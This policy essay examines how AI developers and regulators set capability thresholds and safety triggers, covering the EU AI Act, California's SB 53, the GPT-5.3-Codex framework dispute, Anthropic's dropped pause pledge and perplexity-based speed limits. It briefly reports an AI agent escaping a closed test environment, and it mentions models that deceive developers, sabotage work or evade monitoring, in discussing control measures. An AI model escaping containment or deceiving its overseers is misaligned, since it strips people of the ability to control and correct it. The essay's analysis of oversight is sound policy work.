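How sure a company should be before it acts depends on how these costs compare. Let M be the cost of leaving a dangerous model unprotected, F the cost of protecting a harmless one, and p the probability that the model has crossed. Acting is worthwhile if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

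p > F / (M + F)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once p exceeds 5%. A company that waits until it is 95% sure treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss. Few people would defend that weighting when the response is to filter biology questions. When the response is as expensive as a year without training new models, the two errors may be much closer in severity, and a higher standard of proof is easier to justify.

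### When the safeguards start

Developers and governments use several kinds of trigger for safety commitments, and the choice of trigger can matter more than the model. The table shows how each kind would apply to the five invented translation models from the start of this report. Their scores from January to September were 84%, 88%, 91%, 92% and 95%, and the threshold was 90%.

| Trigger | Safeguards start with |
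|---|---|
| Observed crossing, proved beyond the margin of error | September model |
| Observed crossing, on the best estimate | May model |
| Expected crossing, from the trend so far | March model |
| Failed rule-out | March model |
| Early warning at 79% | January model or an earlier one |
| Computing power used in training | Any of them, whatever its score |

Waiting for an observed crossing produces few false alarms, but it favours developers who test badly, because they are less likely to find the ability. Acting when tests can't rule out a crossing, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, puts the burden of proof on the developer. But *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that companies justify releases partly by pointing to upper limits on the risk, and that fewer and fewer benchmarks can establish those limits. Once no test can show that a new model is below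 the threshold, every new model will meet the trigger, whatever its abilities.

Anthropic based its November determination about AI research on an expected crossing of the threshold. Acting on a forecast lets a company prepare before the ability exists. But outsiders can check a test result more easily than a forecast, and a company that wants to avoid the required response can always forecast slower progress.

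An early-warning level builds the forecast into a fixed margin below the threshold. The margin has to cover measurement error and any progress models make before the next test and while the developer builds safeguards. The invented models gained about 1.4 points a month. If the company tests every two months and needs three months to install safeguards, it has to allow 6.9 points for progress and 3.9 for error, which puts the warning level at about 79%. If progress doubles, the level has to drop to about 72%. Anthropic's research threshold is meant to catch this kind of acceleration, but a company that set its margin on last year's trend will get its warning too late if it happens.

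Google DeepMind uses alert levels of this kind. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for one of its cybersecurity thresholds without reaching the threshold itself. This is more informative than a yes or no because readers learn that a crossing may be near.

Triggers based on training computation are the easiest to assign a date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of the operations used is six times the model's parameters times its training tokens, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would use about 1.02 × 10²⁵. The developer can calculate this before training starts.

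Better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so a new model can fall below a fixed threshold without being less capable than an older one above it. If the computing needed falls to a third each year, an ability that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations today will take 10²⁵ next year and fall below a 10²⁵ threshold the year after. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, each used less than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, and often far less. California's threshold is 10²⁶, but it counts later fine-tuning as well as the original run, so these models may still exceed it, though evidently not by much.

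### The rules in Europe and California

Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using 10²⁵ operations to train a model, or of learning that it will. The company can argue that its model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The threshold therefore determines which companies must start explaining themselves, while later tests determine whether their models are dangerous.

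Those tests come under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. They must also include a safety margin for the limits of their tests. They report their assessment to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time a model goes on the market, and update the report on their most capable models at least every six months.

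California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Anterola and colleagues summarise the law's definition of such a risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Developers must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

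Under both sets of rules, companies choose the level of ability at which safeguards must begin. But a company's own wording can now be enforced, with penalties in California of up to $1 million per violation, so the wording is worth arguing about.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed "in conjunction with"

The first well-known argument of this kind began within six weeks of the California law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had designated "High" in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model could do this, but applied the label as a precaution because it could not rule it out.

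The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accepted the designation but objected to OpenAI's response. Fortune reported the group's allegation that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards against misalignment, which its framework also required at this level. Such safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI failed to follow its published framework and broke the new law.

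OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It read the text as requiring those safeguards only if High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not shown such autonomy, and its internal experts agreed. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the text did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already led a public ranking for long autonomous tasks.

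OpenAI's reading has some merit as policy, because a model that can't act alone for long has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But OpenAI applied two standards of proof to the same release. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, and as lacking autonomy because nobody had demonstrated it. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. If it had used the cautious standard for both, it would probably have been required to apply the safeguards even on its own reading.

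A company that finds its framework unclear can amend the text before a release, and SB 53 gives it a procedure for doing so. Explaining the text only after the release looks much more like changing the requirement to fit the product. SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. This gives some protection to companies that draft vaguely, although failing to follow the framework is a separate violation.

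The same model would have produced different results under other companies' frameworks. Google's cyber threshold depends on expected harm, so a model could meet OpenAI's definition without reaching Google's threshold, as Anterola and colleagues note. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, having earlier named the danger but put off defining one. Later that month it dropped the category from its policy but kept testing for cyber capabilities.

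### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic made a larger change in the same revision, in February 2026. It removed a commitment, in its policy since 2023, to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. Time reported that under the new version, Anthropic would delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

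Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model was dangerous or safe. Governments had done less than it had hoped when it wrote the first policy. And some of the safeguards it had promised for the highest levels, especially security against the best-resourced states, were more than one company could achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while its competitors went ahead.

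The argument about competitors is serious because if a careful developer stops and its rivals don't, the most capable models will come from companies that take less care. All three companies that Anterola and colleagues compared make some allowance for this. Google says its framework will protect society effectively only if others do as much, and OpenAI judges its own risk partly by what other developers have already released.

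But the argument was just as strong in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By 2026, Anthropic might soon have had to give something up to keep it. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had read a draft, told Time that the change was understandable but a bad sign, since it suggested that methods for assessing and limiting risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Critics have another reason for concern because Anthropic's leaders judge whether both conditions for a delay are met. Nobody outside the company can establish when Anthropic was in the lead and thought the risk significant.

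The revised policy determined what Anthropic would do after it announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. In the most distinctive of the plans Zinner describes, called "eyes on everything", Anthropic will record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment, and it wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug-bounty programme combined. It is to describe its progress in risk reports that outsiders review.

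The policy also lists stricter measures, but as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The determination therefore requires the company to watch its research more closely and report on it, but not to stop training, slow down or withhold a model. Anthropic said in its filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

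The date of this crossing matters even if the threshold doesn't force a halt, because monitoring has to start early to be useful. A record of who wrote which code, and of what an AI system changed, can't be reconstructed a year later. If the crossing came in July, Anthropic did four months of fast, partly automated research before its plans for that situation applied.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

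By autumn 2026, the leading companies were asking for limits that would bind all of them. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower capability gains so that work on risks could keep up. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure those gains (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman presented the idea as company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

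Their plan has two principles, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer must show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each one. The yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". It measures how badly a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

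loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 5 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as hard as guessing among five equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity that developers agree not to go below.

Perplexity is attractive as a trigger because it is a single number produced by a fixed procedure, and a developer knows it as soon as pretraining ends (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought it much better than a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently. A model trained that way would fall below the EU's computing threshold, but its perplexity would still reflect its capability.

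On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss figures, welcoming the idea of shared measures and raising three objections to using loss as a limit. The objection with the best evidence is that pretraining loss can't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, includes the figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

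Kaplan also argued that developers could make their loss look worse without making the model much less capable. Suppose one common word makes up one token in a hundred, and a model gives it a probability of one half when it comes up. If the developer trains the model to give that word a probability of one in a million, the loss rises by 0.01 × ln(500,000), or 0.13, and a perplexity of 5 becomes 5.7, even though the model has lost no knowledge. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme version, in which a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think auditors who could read the training code and retrain the model would catch crude tricks. Harder cases would remain, such as a company that changes how it divides text into tokens for its own reasons.

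The remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some of its recent incidents. Better measurement would not remove this objection, because it concerns how companies would respond to the cap.

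Together these objections are decisive against perplexity as the only limit. They are weaker against Pachocki's proposal, a limit based on perplexity "and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki had already listed the neglect of later training among the difficulties. Kaplan's alternative keeps loss and adds three measures: a model's overall ability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two companies are closer than the exchange of essays makes them look, though METR and Anthropic could not reach a firm verdict on the last measure in July.

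Larsen and colleagues favour the proposal but rank it below others. They worry mainly about what they call overhang. If companies keep discovering better methods while a cap stops them from using those methods in large models, a company that later breaks the cap can catch up very quickly, and a thief can take the unused discoveries. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research into such methods too.

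Of the five parts of a complete promise, OpenAI's plan has a candidate for the test and a general idea of the response. Constantin points out that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The slowdowns that have happened so far came about in other ways. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had also delayed training.

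### Repairing the trigger

Fixing the test and the cut-off in advance would have prevented much of the trouble over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI would have had to state how it measured autonomy and what result would require safeguards. It would also stop a company from choosing its standard of proof after seeing the score. However, a test stops working if it saturates or leaks into training data, and the company would still be bound to it. To deal with this, a company can write into its framework that when a test stops working, the threshold counts as not ruled out until a harder test replaces the old one, and that it will score its older models on the new test as well. Anterola and colleagues' harmonised thresholds apply the same idea across companies.

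An outside judge is the natural remedy when the evidence is secret. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include testing and auditing, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and evaluators who work inside companies with employee-level access. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. METR's weeks at the company showed that they can produce a better account than the company's own, but also that readers may see little of the evidence. A judge needs the right to publish a verdict with a probability attached, even when the reasons stay confidential. It also needs a standard to apply, and the panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on never had a public one. Someone other than the company should choose and pay the judge, or at least be able to stop the company from dismissing it.

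Scheduled reassessment limits how long a mistaken judgment can last, and the right interval depends on how fast models improve. METR estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 89 to 131 days.

| Time between assessments | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|
| Three months | 1.6 to 2.0 times |
| Six months | 2.6 to 4.1 times |
| One year | 6.9 to 17 times |

California requires companies to review their frameworks at least once a year, which is too slow for the thresholds in them, even though each new model comes with its own report. The EU code uses six months, but a model can still change a lot in that time if the company keeps improving it after release. Assessing every model before its first wide use inside the company would help more than reviewing more often, because some of the most capable models stay internal for months.

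The last remedy is to stop basing every decision on a single threshold. Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from a model as the harm under ordinary public access multiplied by a factor for how the company releases it. The factor is 1 for public access, lower for vetted customers and possibly higher for open weights. Suppose a model would add 100 units of expected harm with public access, and the factors are 0.1 for vetted customers and 3 for open weights. If society will accept at most 50 units, the company can offer the model to vetted customers, but must add safeguards before a public release and should not publish the weights. A 20% error in the estimate would change none of those decisions, but if they all depended on a single threshold at 100, it could change all of them. The factors are guesses at present, as Anterola and colleagues say of their own.

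Painter's worry about danger that rises too gradually to notice applies especially to graded responses, because each small step looks acceptable next to the previous one. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports 2025 interviews with 25 AI researchers, who were split on regulatory "red lines", though almost all favoured more transparency. Companies could sensibly use graded steps for measures they can reverse, such as filters and customer checks, and keep a fixed line, with an outside judge and a wide safety margin, for the few they can't, such as publishing a model's weights.
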